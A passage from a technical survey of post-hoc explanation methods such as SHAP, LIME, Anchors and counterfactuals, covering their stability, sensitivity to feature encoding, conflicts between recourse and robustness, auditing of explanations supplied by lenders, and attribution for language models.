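with a minimum of zero. A feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so a change in the top feature's score counts five times as much as the same change in the fifth's. On three business datasets and four types of tree model, SHAP scored between 0.81 and 0.97 and LIME between 0.52 and 0.83, with SHAP ahead in all 12 combinations. However, they used TreeSHAP, so the result is good evidence that TreeSHAP is steadier than LIME on tree models, but it doesn't show how KernelSHAP would compare. A fair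 test of the two model-agnostic methods would give them similar numbers of queries and report the variation between reruns beside the effect of changing the input.

The model also affects these scores. For a random forest, the index had a correlation of 0.72 with the stability of the predictions, so much of the forest's good result probably comes from its smooth output. For the other three types of model, the correlation was only 0.33 to 0.44. Accuracy did not predict stability well. On data about employees leaving a company, two models had the same F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the rarer class), 0.333, but their SHAP explanations scored 0.77 and 0.96 for stability. Adding synthetic records of the rarer class raised a LightGBM model's F1 score from 0.375 to 0.448 but reduced the stability of its explanations from 0.94 to 0.70, and the explanations for some employees scored zero.

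The choice of measure also affects how stable a model's explanations appear. Random forests and CatBoost models scored almost the same on this index, at 0.927 and 0.924, but they scored 0.84 and 0.31 on a version of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, converted so that 1 means perfect stability. That measure considers only the worst neighbour and counts all features equally, so one unstable minor feature can make the score low. It suits someone who needs every feature's attribution to be stable, while the index is better for someone who reads only the top few reasons.

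### Changing how a feature is encoded

A model can receive the same fact in several forms. Age, for example, can be a number, a ten-year band or one of three groups. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages in different ways, trained a new income model each time and compared the SHAP scores. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. The data had only eight original features, but the ranking was longer because every category had its own column. When age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. Finer groups generally made age more important.

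They also merged racial categories, for example into "white" and "everyone else". The average importance of race fell under every such grouping. When the categories were "Asian" and "everyone else", race was the top feature for far fewer people, but its average score for those people was higher than before the merge.

The experiment shows that a low score for race may depend on how somebody defined the racial categories. This isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. Each model learned from different data, and a model that can't distinguish between Black and Asian applicants can't treat them differently, which a faithful explanation should reflect.

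Patel used the same random forest throughout, trained on the Adult data with exact ages, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. He explained predictions for the same 120 people under every condition, producing 3,240 KernelSHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. As a baseline, he reran each method with a different seed on the unchanged ages and measured how much the score for age moved. The table gives the median change from banding divided by that baseline.

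| Age bands | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's scores changed by more than their random variation in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. This is partly because LIME's random variation was about six times as large. But SHAP's scores also changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, measured as a share of each explanation's total. With three bands of equal width, age's share typically changed by 5.2 percentage points for SHAP and 1.2 for LIME.

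At most 5.8% of people got a different predicted class, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in the SHAP score for age while keeping the same class. The rankings were steady, with the same top three features in the typical case. Someone who reads only the top three reasons would therefore notice little, but comparing the sizes of the scores could change their view of how much age mattered.

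LIME's smaller changes do not show that it is more trustworthy. Its surrogate had a median R² of 0.545 before any banding, so it typically missed almost half of the variation in the model's output. The median never fell below 0.543 after banding, so banding did not cause the poor fit, and R² did not reveal that the weights had changed. LIME also fits a straight line to an output that now moves in steps, which may average the steps away.

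SHAP's larger response may be correct. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, banding the ages before they reach the model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a banded age, using background people whose ages are also banded. With three equal-width bands, everyone younger than about 41 is assigned an age of 29.2, so SHAP explains a 20-year-old as if she were 29.2. Her score for age should change if the model treats those two ages differently. The experiment can't separate this effect from any sensitivity in the method itself, and it covers only one feature of one dataset.

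### Splitting and merging features

SHAP divides credit among features, so the number of features affects how much each one gets. In the toy loan model, with an all-zero reference, SHAP splits 0.5 equally between low debt and no late payments. Suppose the lender instead stores debt using one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. There are now two debt columns, "low debt" and "high debt", and one is always 1 and the other 0. A model could require both columns to have the right value, or accept either one. The two versions score every possible applicant identically, because the columns never contradict each other.

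| Features given to SHAP | Income | Debt | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| one debt column | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| two debt columns, model requires both | 0.30 | 0.167 + 0.167 | 0.167 |
| two debt columns, model accepts either | 0.30 | 0.083 + 0.083 | 0.333 |
| debt and payments merged into one feature | 0.30 | 0.50 together | |

Debt's total is 0.333 in the second row and 0.167 in the third. The difference comes entirely from impossible applicants, whose debt is both low and high or neither. SHAP creates them when it changes one debt column without the other. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* warns about such combinations and recommends putting the encoding inside the function that SHAP explains, so that SHAP changes the original feature as a whole. Patel did the same, which kept his explanations to 12 features instead of 106 columns.

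The second row is an example of a general property of Shapley values. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies payments to people who supply data. Under the Shapley value, two providers who are both essential each get half. If one of them registers under two names and all three registrations are essential, that provider gets two thirds. The paper proves that no payment rule can match the Shapley value exactly for the registered names and also stop providers from gaining this way.

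People often add up the scores of a feature's one-hot columns to get the feature's total score. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this a common misconception, and the table shows why, since neither sum equals 0.25. The paper recommends the Owen value, which first divides the credit among whole features and then each feature's share among its columns. For the loan model, the two debt columns would get 0.125 each and payments would get 0.25. Hwang and colleagues added up the columns for race, so some of the change they measured when they merged categories could come from having fewer columns.

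In the last row of the table, merging debt and payments moves income from first place to second. *Shapley Sets* (2023) recommends merging features whenever they interact, on the grounds that their joint effect belongs to none of them alone. That is reasonable for this model, in which low debt does not help someone with late payments. It is less helpful in a large model where most features interact, since a single group containing everything would get all the credit. Whichever grouping is used, a claim that income was the "most important" feature means little without a list of the features it was compared with.

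### Equally accurate models with different reasons

In the earlier example comparing marginal and conditional SHAP, the lender's past applicants all had either both high income and low debt or neither. One model could approve people with low debt and no late payments, and another could approve people with high income and no late payments. The two models would make the same decision for every past applicant, so they would be equally accurate on these records. For an approved applicant with all three advantages, the SHAP scores are as follows.

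| Model and version of SHAP | Income | Debt | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt model, marginal | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| income model, marginal | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| either model, conditional | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.417 |

Marginal SHAP gives different explanations for the two models because the models are different, and both explanations are faithful. Conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for both because it averages only over the kinds of applicant in the records, and the models agree about those applicants. Its scores are therefore stable when the lender replaces one model with the other, but you can't tell from them which model is in use.

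Real features are rarely so perfectly correlated, but the same thing happens whenever more than one rule fits the data. Accuracy on past records then doesn't determine the reasons for a decision, or even the decision itself. Vascotto and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network on each of their datasets. On HELOC, all three gave the same prediction for only 358 of 500 test records.

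They propose averaging the attributions from several models, which shrinks the scores that the models disagree about. For the two lenders' models, the average is 0.1875 each for income and debt and 0.375 for payments. These averages might sensibly summarize what the data support, but they are wrong about both models, so they would poorly explain a decision that only one model made. Averaging can also hide strong disagreement. Vascotto and colleagues note that two equal positive scores and a negative one twice as large would average to zero.

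### Why counterfactuals fail after retraining

An applicant has a low income, high debt and no late payments. Her nearest counterfactual is low debt under the first model and high income under the second. If the lender switches to the second model while she is paying off her debt, it will refuse her again, although the advice was correct when she received it.

Much smaller changes to a model can also make the advice fail, because the nearest counterfactual usually lies just across the decision boundary. Suppose a lender requires £10,000 in savings, and each retraining moves this threshold by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of £500. An applicant who saves exactly £10,000 then has a 50% chance of refusal. People also follow advice imprecisely. If the applicant's savings miss her target by an independent random amount with the same standard deviation, the two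 errors combined have a standard deviation of about £707.

| Savings recommended | Refused if only the threshold moves | Refused if her savings also vary |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| £10,500 | 16% | 24% |
| £11,000 | 2% | 8% |
| £11,500 | 0.1% | 2% |

Adding £1,000 to the recommended savings makes the advice much safer but asks more of the applicant. A recommendation of £10,000 would pass the usual validity test, but that test uses only the original model, so it doesn't measure the risk that the advice will fail if the model changes.

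Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured the risk for neural networks in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They define a counterfactual's invalidation rate as the share of retrained models that no longer give it the promised outcome. They retrained each network with the same settings, changing only the random seed or a single training record, and found invalidation rates of up to 94%, though this was the worst result and not a typical one. But a change of seed is about the smallest difference two trained models can have, and a bank that retrains on two more years of data will usually change its model much more.

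Moving further past the boundary always makes a counterfactual safer in a linear model, but Black and colleagues prove that this isn't true of neural networks. These can have many boundaries, so moving away from one can mean approaching another. Suppose a lender's more complicated model approves only applicants with savings between £10,000 and £12,000, perhaps because few past applicants had more, and that both limits move as before. Advice to save £11,000 then fails about 5% of the time, but advice to save £11,800 fails about 34% of the time. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the distance to a counterfactual explained only about 5% of the variation in invalidation rates in nearly every case, and some distant counterfactuals failed more often than closer ones.

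Their alternative, Stable Neighbor Search, looks for a counterfactual where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. A small change to the network's weights should then be less likely to move a decision boundary past that point. In their tests, this produced more consistent counterfactuals with a fairly small increase in distance from the original input. The method uses the network's gradients, so it isn't model-agnostic.

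A lender that can retrain its own model can use a simpler test, which works for any type of model. It trains several versions with different seeds and samples of the data, and gives only advice that works on all of them. If the advice works on 20 out of 20 versions, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The test covers only the kinds of change that the lender tries, and an outsider who can only query the current model can't run it. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant however much the model changed.

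### Why recourse and robustness conflict

Advice can also change abruptly between two similar people, even when the model stays the same. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no attribution method can avoid such jumps and still help everyone who could be helped. Their theorem also covers counterfactuals, because the change from the original input to the counterfactual is, like an attribution, a list of numbers, one per feature.

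The theorem concerns two properties. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change in a person's features that would get her the outcome she wants, whenever such a change exists within some limit. The sizes of the scores don't matter. An attribution is robust if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps between neighbouring inputs. For almost any definition of the outcome a person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

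One of their examples is an automatic check that accepts a profile photograph if the person contrasts enough with the background. Let g be the background's brightness minus the person's, and suppose that the model computes g² and accepts the photograph if the result is at least 100. A photograph then passes if g is at least 10 or at most −10. Suppose also that the user can change g by no more than 15.

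| Current g | Changes that work |
|---|---|
| 6 | only a lighter background, since −10 is 16 away |
| between −5 and 5 | a lighter or a darker background |
| −6 | only a darker background |

A recourse-sensitive attribution must be positive at 6, to recommend lightening, and negative at −6, to recommend darkening. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. But every photograph in that range is rejected and could be fixed by lightening or darkening, and a score of zero recommends neither change. So the attribution must either be discontinuous or fail to help someone whose photograph could be fixed.

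The nearest counterfactual always gives advice that works, but a small change in the photograph can reverse that advice. At g = 0.1 the advice is to lighten the background by 9.9, and at g = −0.1 it is to darken it by 9.9. The model's gradient, 2g, changes smoothly and gives the correct direction of change for every rejected photograph except those with g = 0, where it is zero. In an experiment on one rejected photograph, Fokkema and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave nearly uniform scores across the image. None of them would have helped the user, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

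Although the exact failure occurs only at g = 0, nearby inputs are also affected. The gradient is very small near that point, so a user who reads a small score as "this hardly matters" will give up on the one change that would work. Only a photograph with g = 0 exactly has two nearest counterfactuals, but any two similar photographs on opposite sides of that point get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues add that, for some models, every possible input could be close to such a point.

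The theorem doesn't apply to every model. The nearest counterfactual is provably both recourse sensitive and robust if the accepted inputs form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does a lender that requires both an income above one limit and debt below another. A lender that accepts either a high income or large savings does not. If an applicant is equally far from both limits, a small change can switch the advice from raising income to raising savings. Since most useful models offer more than one route to approval, the conflict is probably common.

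When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse, which seems right for someone who needs to know what to do. They also suggest describing the input differently. If the explanation uses the size of the contrast instead of g, the advice for every rejected photograph is to increase it. Another option is to list all the changes that work. The lists for g = 0.1 and g = −0.1 both contain a lighter and a darker background, and the amounts are almost the same in the two lists, so two similar users get similar advice. DiCE's sets of counterfactuals come close to this, but a search that returns only a few options may still give each user different ones.

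## Checking explanations supplied by an interested party

The tests described so far need someone who can query the model and rerun the explanation method. A refused loan applicant can usually do neither, and the only explanation she gets comes from the lender that refused her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two sides want different things. When developers debug their own model, everyone gains from an accurate explanation. But a lender that must explain a refusal knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest it, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so. An employer that screens applications with a model has a similar reason to prefer explanations that make its hiring look fair.

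Changing the background data can reverse a SHAP ranking. A lender can therefore run SHAP several times with different background data and send the applicant the result it likes, without falsifying anything.

### What the provider controls

Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided on race alone but whose LIME and SHAP explanations omitted race. LIME was easier to manipulate than SHAP. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), providers can make counterfactual searches return misleading results too.

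| Method | What the explanation depends on that a provider controls |
|---|---|
| LIME | the neighbourhood, the random seed, the number of features shown, and the model's outputs for artificial inputs |
| SHAP | the background data, the grouping of features, and the model's outputs for artificial inputs |
| Anchors | the ranges for numerical features, the precision threshold, and the model's outputs for artificial inputs |
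| Counterfactuals | the distance measure, the starting points of the search, and the choice among several valid answers |

The model's outputs for artificial inputs matter because no real applicant has those inputs, so a provider can change the outputs without changing any real decision.

Direct evidence about Anchors is missing, but the method also relies on artificial inputs, so it would be unwise to assume that it is safer. The nearest evidence comes from honest use. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on income, reoffending and Lending Club loans, and on all three datasets found anchors for opposite predictions that covered some of the same inputs. Someone who meets both rules gets only one decision, and the provider could cite the rule that matches it as if that rule had determined the decision.

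The provider also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals, and in one test fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. These differences arose without any intent to deceive, which suggests it would be hard to prove that a provider had picked a model for its explanations.

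### What one applicant can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user can't verify a remote provider's explanation of a single decision, because one decision is always compatible with many models, including models that ignore the feature the provider wants to hide. They compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. A person turned away can check that the reason applies to her and is consistent with the refusal, but not whether everyone else it applies to is refused too.

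Campaigners catch bouncers who hide racial discrimination behind a false reason by sending several people who differ only in skin colour. False explanations of a model's decisions must also produce an inconsistency somewhere, so several users who compare their explanations might find one. Le Merrer and Trédan used a neural network trained on German credit data to calculate the chance of this, and found that it is low in practice.

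### Auditing many explanations together

Comparing explanations works better with more people and a clear idea of what to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data an organised comparison would need. Their auditor, which could be a regulator or a group of users, sees a random sample of people, along with the decision and explanation each person received. It can't invent test cases or look inside the model. These limits are realistic when a provider discloses as little as it can.

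In this format, an explanation of the decision for a person x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that should match the model f inside R. An anchor fits exactly, since R contains everyone who satisfies the rule and g gives them all the same decision. LIME's surrogate can serve as g, but the provider would have to state the region, because a list of weights doesn't include one. A counterfactual presented as the closest one also fits, with R containing everyone closer to x than the counterfactual is.

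SHAP doesn't fit the format because a list of scores specifies neither a region nor a classifier. The auditor therefore has nothing to compare with other people's decisions, so falling outside the format doesn't make SHAP safer.

The audit uses two measures:

local loss at x = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

explainability loss = P( local loss at x ≥ γ )

Here x and x′ are people drawn from the population, and γ is the error rate at which the auditor considers an explanation unacceptable. An anchor's local loss is 1 minus its precision.

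Suppose the toy lender again explains every approval with "low debt", which is right for only half of the people it covers, but gives correct anchors for every refusal. Each approved applicant's explanation then has a local loss of 1/2. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender approves a quarter of applicants. With γ = 0.05, the explainability loss is therefore 1/4. The average local loss would be 1/8, the same as if every explanation were wrong for one in eight of the people it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use the threshold γ to distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

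### How the data needed grows as regions shrink

To estimate a local loss, the auditor needs other people from the same region. The audit therefore depends on locality (λ), the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. For the toy lender's correct anchors, λ is 1/4.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound on the data needed. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the final estimate. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the audit gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time if the number of people in the sample is no more than

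c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the data needed.

Pooling this weak evidence can fail even when an auditor has one person in each of thousands of regions. Suppose each person's anchor covers her region and predicts her own decision for everyone in it. One lender approves half of the people in every region, so each of its anchors is wrong for half of the people it covers. Another approves everyone in half of the regions and nobody in the rest, so its anchors are always right. An auditor who sees one person per region finds 50% approvals in both cases, and every anchor matches the decision it came with. To tell the lenders apart, the auditor needs at least two people from the same region. The proof uses a more elaborate construction in which the auditor learns nothing even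 from several people per region.

They also give a procedure that works when regions are large enough. It splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from the first part on the people in the second. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the estimate. If γ and both tolerances are 0.1 and the smallest region holds 1% of the population, this comes to about a million. The auditor wants to know whether a local loss is above or below 10% to within one percentage point, which takes up to 10,000 people per region, and only one person in a hundred falls in the smallest.

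Regions can cover far less than 1% of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the inner and outer spheres the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. The last column of the table gives the sample size at which an auditor could expect to find 100 people in such a region.

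| Features | Largest possible share of the data in the region | Sample needed for 100 people in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 116 billion |

The German credit data have 20 features, and 116 billion is far more than the number of people alive. But real credit data don't lie on spheres, and this example concerns linear explanations. Anchors do much better on small tables because the method looks for rules that cover many records. Even the stricter of Dasgupta and colleagues' two anchors for the farm worker covered plenty of test records to check it against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be audited on tables with few features. Auditing them doesn't work on images, because hardly any real photograph contains the parts of another photograph that an anchor requires.

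The lower bound is also a worst case, and λ is a minimum, so one person with an unusually narrow anchor can make the whole audit look infeasible. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative condition that applies directly to anchors. It analyses how much data is needed to estimate the average decision in each person's region, with errors averaged over the population. The amount depends largely on the size of the largest group of people in which nobody falls in another member's region. If that size is at most α, then no more than 2λα of the population can have regions holding λ or less of the data. If α = 20, for example, at most 4% of people have regions holding 0.1% of the data or less, so an auditor could set those explanations aside and still check the rest. If the explanations use very many small, separate regions, α is huge and the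 negative result still holds.

An explanation can pass the audit and still mislead, because an anchor can have a local loss of zero while containing a feature that the model does not use. A provider could exploit this by citing a harmless feature instead of a correlated one it would rather not disclose. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

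### Changing how the auditor runs the method

An auditor who can query the model can produce their own explanations instead of relying on the provider's, but the model may behave differently on the artificial inputs that the explanation method uses. To make those inputs more realistic, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replaced the usual sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators that learn the patterns in the training data. They made the test harder by giving the deceptive models the same generators. They counted an explanation as successful if it ranked the sensitive feature first.

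Two of the three generators made LIME considerably harder to mislead on the COMPAS reoffending data and the German credit data, but not on a dataset about crime in US communities. That dataset has 100 features, many of them shares that must add up to 1, and the generators probably failed to reproduce these strict relationships. The third generator made LIME easier to mislead. SHAP improved most with a generator based on random trees, but remained easier to mislead than the improved LIME. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, was fairly resistant without any change.

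The new sampling barely changed SHAP's explanations of honest models but changed LIME's considerably, so an auditor who uses it with LIME is also answering a somewhat different question. The sampling requires training data, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to make available to inspectors. A generator may not be good enough for a new dataset, but the auditor doesn't need to succeed every time, because a few explanations that include race are enough to justify an investigation.

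*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead has the auditor look for abnormal answers to the method's queries and then correct the explanation. This worked on several datasets, and SHAP was easier to defend than LIME, the reverse of what Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found. The defences differ, so neither result shows that one method is safer in general. The 2022 defence needs realistic records, which can be expensive to collect, and it may miss a provider that manipulates only occasionally.

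*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 against weaker attempts at concealment and then declined gradually as the attempts improved, whereas LIME's fell sharply. Chauhan and colleagues did not test the combination against a model designed to mislead it, or check how well it explains models that conceal nothing. Multiplying also seems a poor way to detect concealment. If LIME gives race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score. Two negative scores also give a positive product, so the direction of the effect is lost. It would be simpler to run both methods and investigate any sensitive feature that either ranks highly.

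Letting the auditor choose the settings prevents the provider from picking the most flattering of several honest explanations, but it offers much less protection against a model built to conceal something. In Slack and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, explanations were equally misleading when LIME's kernel width varied from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features, or when SHAP's background had 5 or 15 cluster centres instead of 10. An all-zero background made the concealment more effective. Changing the method helped more. Models built to mislead LIME failed to mislead SHAP, although models built to mislead SHAP sometimes misled LIME too. It is an open question whether the same is true of counterfactual searches.

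### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions. For example, she can check whether a lender discriminates by comparing approval rates between groups on records she chooses. This is good advice for an examiner with a specific suspicion. But they go too far in concluding that explanations are then useless, because an applicant who wants a loan next year still needs to know what to change.

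Direct tests have a weakness of their own, which is that the provider may answer the auditor differently from its customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. A few false answers can be enough. In an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a provider can hide a difference of one percentage point in approval rates by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly knows the true answers for 20 of the 400, the chance that the two changes include one of those is only

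1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Godinot and colleagues therefore require the provider to label a much larger set of people. The auditor uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. The provider has to falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of passing, so the auditor is more likely to catch one. They designed the protocol for fairness audits, but it could also protect the decisions an auditor uses to check explanations. It doesn't establish whether the explanations are any good.

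An examiner with full access to the code and training data can confirm that the provider ran a standard method with sensible settings, retrain the model, and generate alternative explanations. Bordt and colleagues doubt that these checks establish much, because several explanations may be equally defensible and the examiner has no standard for calling the provider's choice wrong. An examiner with access to the model also still needs data. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating the average decision in each region can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, because the average depends on who is in the population.

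### Proving that the explanation was computed as stated

Full access is often unrealistic because companies keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a LIME explanation without seeing the model. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them, so the lender can't later swap in a different model for some customers or for the explanations. LIME's settings can be public or committed in the same way. The lender then gives each applicant the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the calculation was correct while revealing nothing else about the weights.

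The proof has to cover every step of LIME. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, which together determine the altered copies, so neither side can choose a convenient sample. The proof then confirms each copy's weight and the model's output for it. Solving LIME's regression inside the proof would be slow, so the lender solves it beforehand and proves only that the solution is within a small margin of the best possible one.

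In tests on three datasets, generating a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant called BorderLIME, which finds a nearby input with a different prediction and explains that instead, took 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 for the equivalent standard version. These times and sizes are practical for a loan decision. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, the forests had five or six trees, and LIME used 300 altered copies instead of the usual 5,000, so proofs for larger models may need much more time and space.

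A valid proof doesn't make the explanation accurate. With 300 copies and the default kernel width, about 26% of random samples would rank income and debt in the wrong order for the toy lender's approved applicant. ExpProof prevents the lender from choosing one of those samples, but the applicant could still receive one by chance, with a valid proof. The proof would also be valid if the surrogate fit badly.

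Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could commit to a model it had trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing this requires a proof about the training as well. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used kind of boosted-tree model. It lets a developer prove that a committed model came from running the stated training algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the dataset. This rules out tampering with the model after training or secretly using a different algorithm. However, the developer still chooses the dataset, so a lender could commit to records of its own past discrimination and correctly prove that it trained its model on them.

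## Applying the methods to text and language models

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all need the model's output for inputs with some features missing. In a table, a value from another record can replace a missing one, but a missing word in a sentence has no such obvious substitute, so whoever applies the method has to choose what replaces it. A text can also have hundreds of words, each of them a feature, and a language model's answer may be a paragraph instead of a number.

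### What it means to remove a word

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and it moves every later word to a new position. *COFT* (2026), which describes a way to reduce bias in language models' reasoning, instead replaces each sensitive word with neutral mask markers. It uses one marker for each token (a word or part of a word), so the later words keep their positions. The paper advises against substituting another word because that adds information, as when "Irish" is changed to "French" and the sentence still gives somebody's nationality.

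A marker used to hide text is neutral only if the model treats it as a blank. *OmniTrace* (2026) compared two ways of hiding a text passage from models that also read images. The first replaced every token in the passage with the same average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). This typically cut the probability of each token in the answer by a factor of about 5.5, regardless of the passage. The second used blank tokens, which cut the probability by only about 3%. The first method therefore measured the damage from the replacement rather than the importance of the passage. For video and audio, the two methods gave similar results.

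*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes how to make a model's attention mechanism skip a token, which excludes the token without replacing it. This requires access to the model's internals. Retraining the model on texts with gaps is another remedy, but users can't retrain a model they reach only through an online interface (*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, 2026). For a black-box model, that leaves deletion and replacement, and it is worth trying both to see whether the scores change.

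### One sentence with two sets of scores

Suppose a toy classifier gives "slow" a score of −1 and "fast" a score of +1. The word "not" reverses the score of the next word, and all other words score 0. "The service was not slow" therefore scores +1. The table shows SHAP's scores for "not" and "slow" under two ways of removing "slow", with the rest of the sentence fixed. In both cases, "not" is removed by deleting it.

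| Words kept | "slow" deleted | "slow" replaced with "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| both | "not slow": +1 | "not slow": +1 |
| only "slow" | "slow": −1 | "slow": −1 |
| only "not" | "not": 0 | "not fast": −1 |
| neither | no opinion: 0 | "fast": +1 |
| **SHAP score of "not"** | 1 | 0 |
| **SHAP score of "slow"** | 0 | 0 |

With deletion, SHAP compares the sentence with one that expresses no opinion, and "not" gets credit for the whole difference in score. With replacement, it compares the sentence with "The service was fast", which also scores +1, so there is no difference to share out and both words get zero. Both calculations are correct, but it would be wrong to read the zeros as meaning that the words don't matter, because changing either word alone lowers the score by 2.

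Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, combined deletion and replacement to explain FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT gave 0.94 to a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for this quarter. For the comparison, they deleted "strong", replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and changed "quarter" to "year", and the score fell to −0.04. SHAP attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "quarter".

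They also proved that a word can't get a negative score if using it instead of its replacement never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. This is reassuring for a word like "strong" but doesn't help with "not", whose effect depends on the word that follows.

### How the number of queries grows

A text with n words has 2ⁿ subsets of words, which is 64 for a six-word sentence, about a million for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. Treating whole phrases or sentences as features reduces the number, but then the explanation can't show which word within them mattered.

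*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares several ways of reducing the number of model queries. Storing and reusing each output means the software needs only one query per subset. A sliding window considers only the subsets of a few neighbouring features at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place. Removing one feature at a time requires the fewest queries.

| Method | Queries for 10 features | Queries for 20 features |
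|---|---|---|
| One feature removed at a time | 11 | 21 |
| Sliding window of three features | 64 | 144 |
| Exact SHAP, reusing outputs | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| Exact SHAP, without reuse | 10,240 | 21 million |

The two methods that need less computation don't guarantee that the scores add up. The sliding window can also give different scores to two features that contribute equally, because it misses combinations of words that are far apart.

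### Turning generated text into a number

SHAP and LIME need a number to explain, such as a classifier's probability. For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks parts of the prompt and measures how probable the original answer remains. This requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. The measured probability also depends on the answer's exact wording, so it can fall even if the model would have given the same answer in other words.

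Naudot and colleagues instead have the model write a new answer each time and measure how similar its embedding is to the original answer's. This works with any model that returns text. However, "take the tablets with food" and "do not take the tablets with food" may count as similar because they share most of their words.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues show that SHAP's scores then may not add up to the correct total, because an output that should cancel out in the calculation has a different value each time it appears. Reusing stored outputs restores the exact sum, but it can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise, and storing and reusing the average for each subset of the input also keeps the sum exact.

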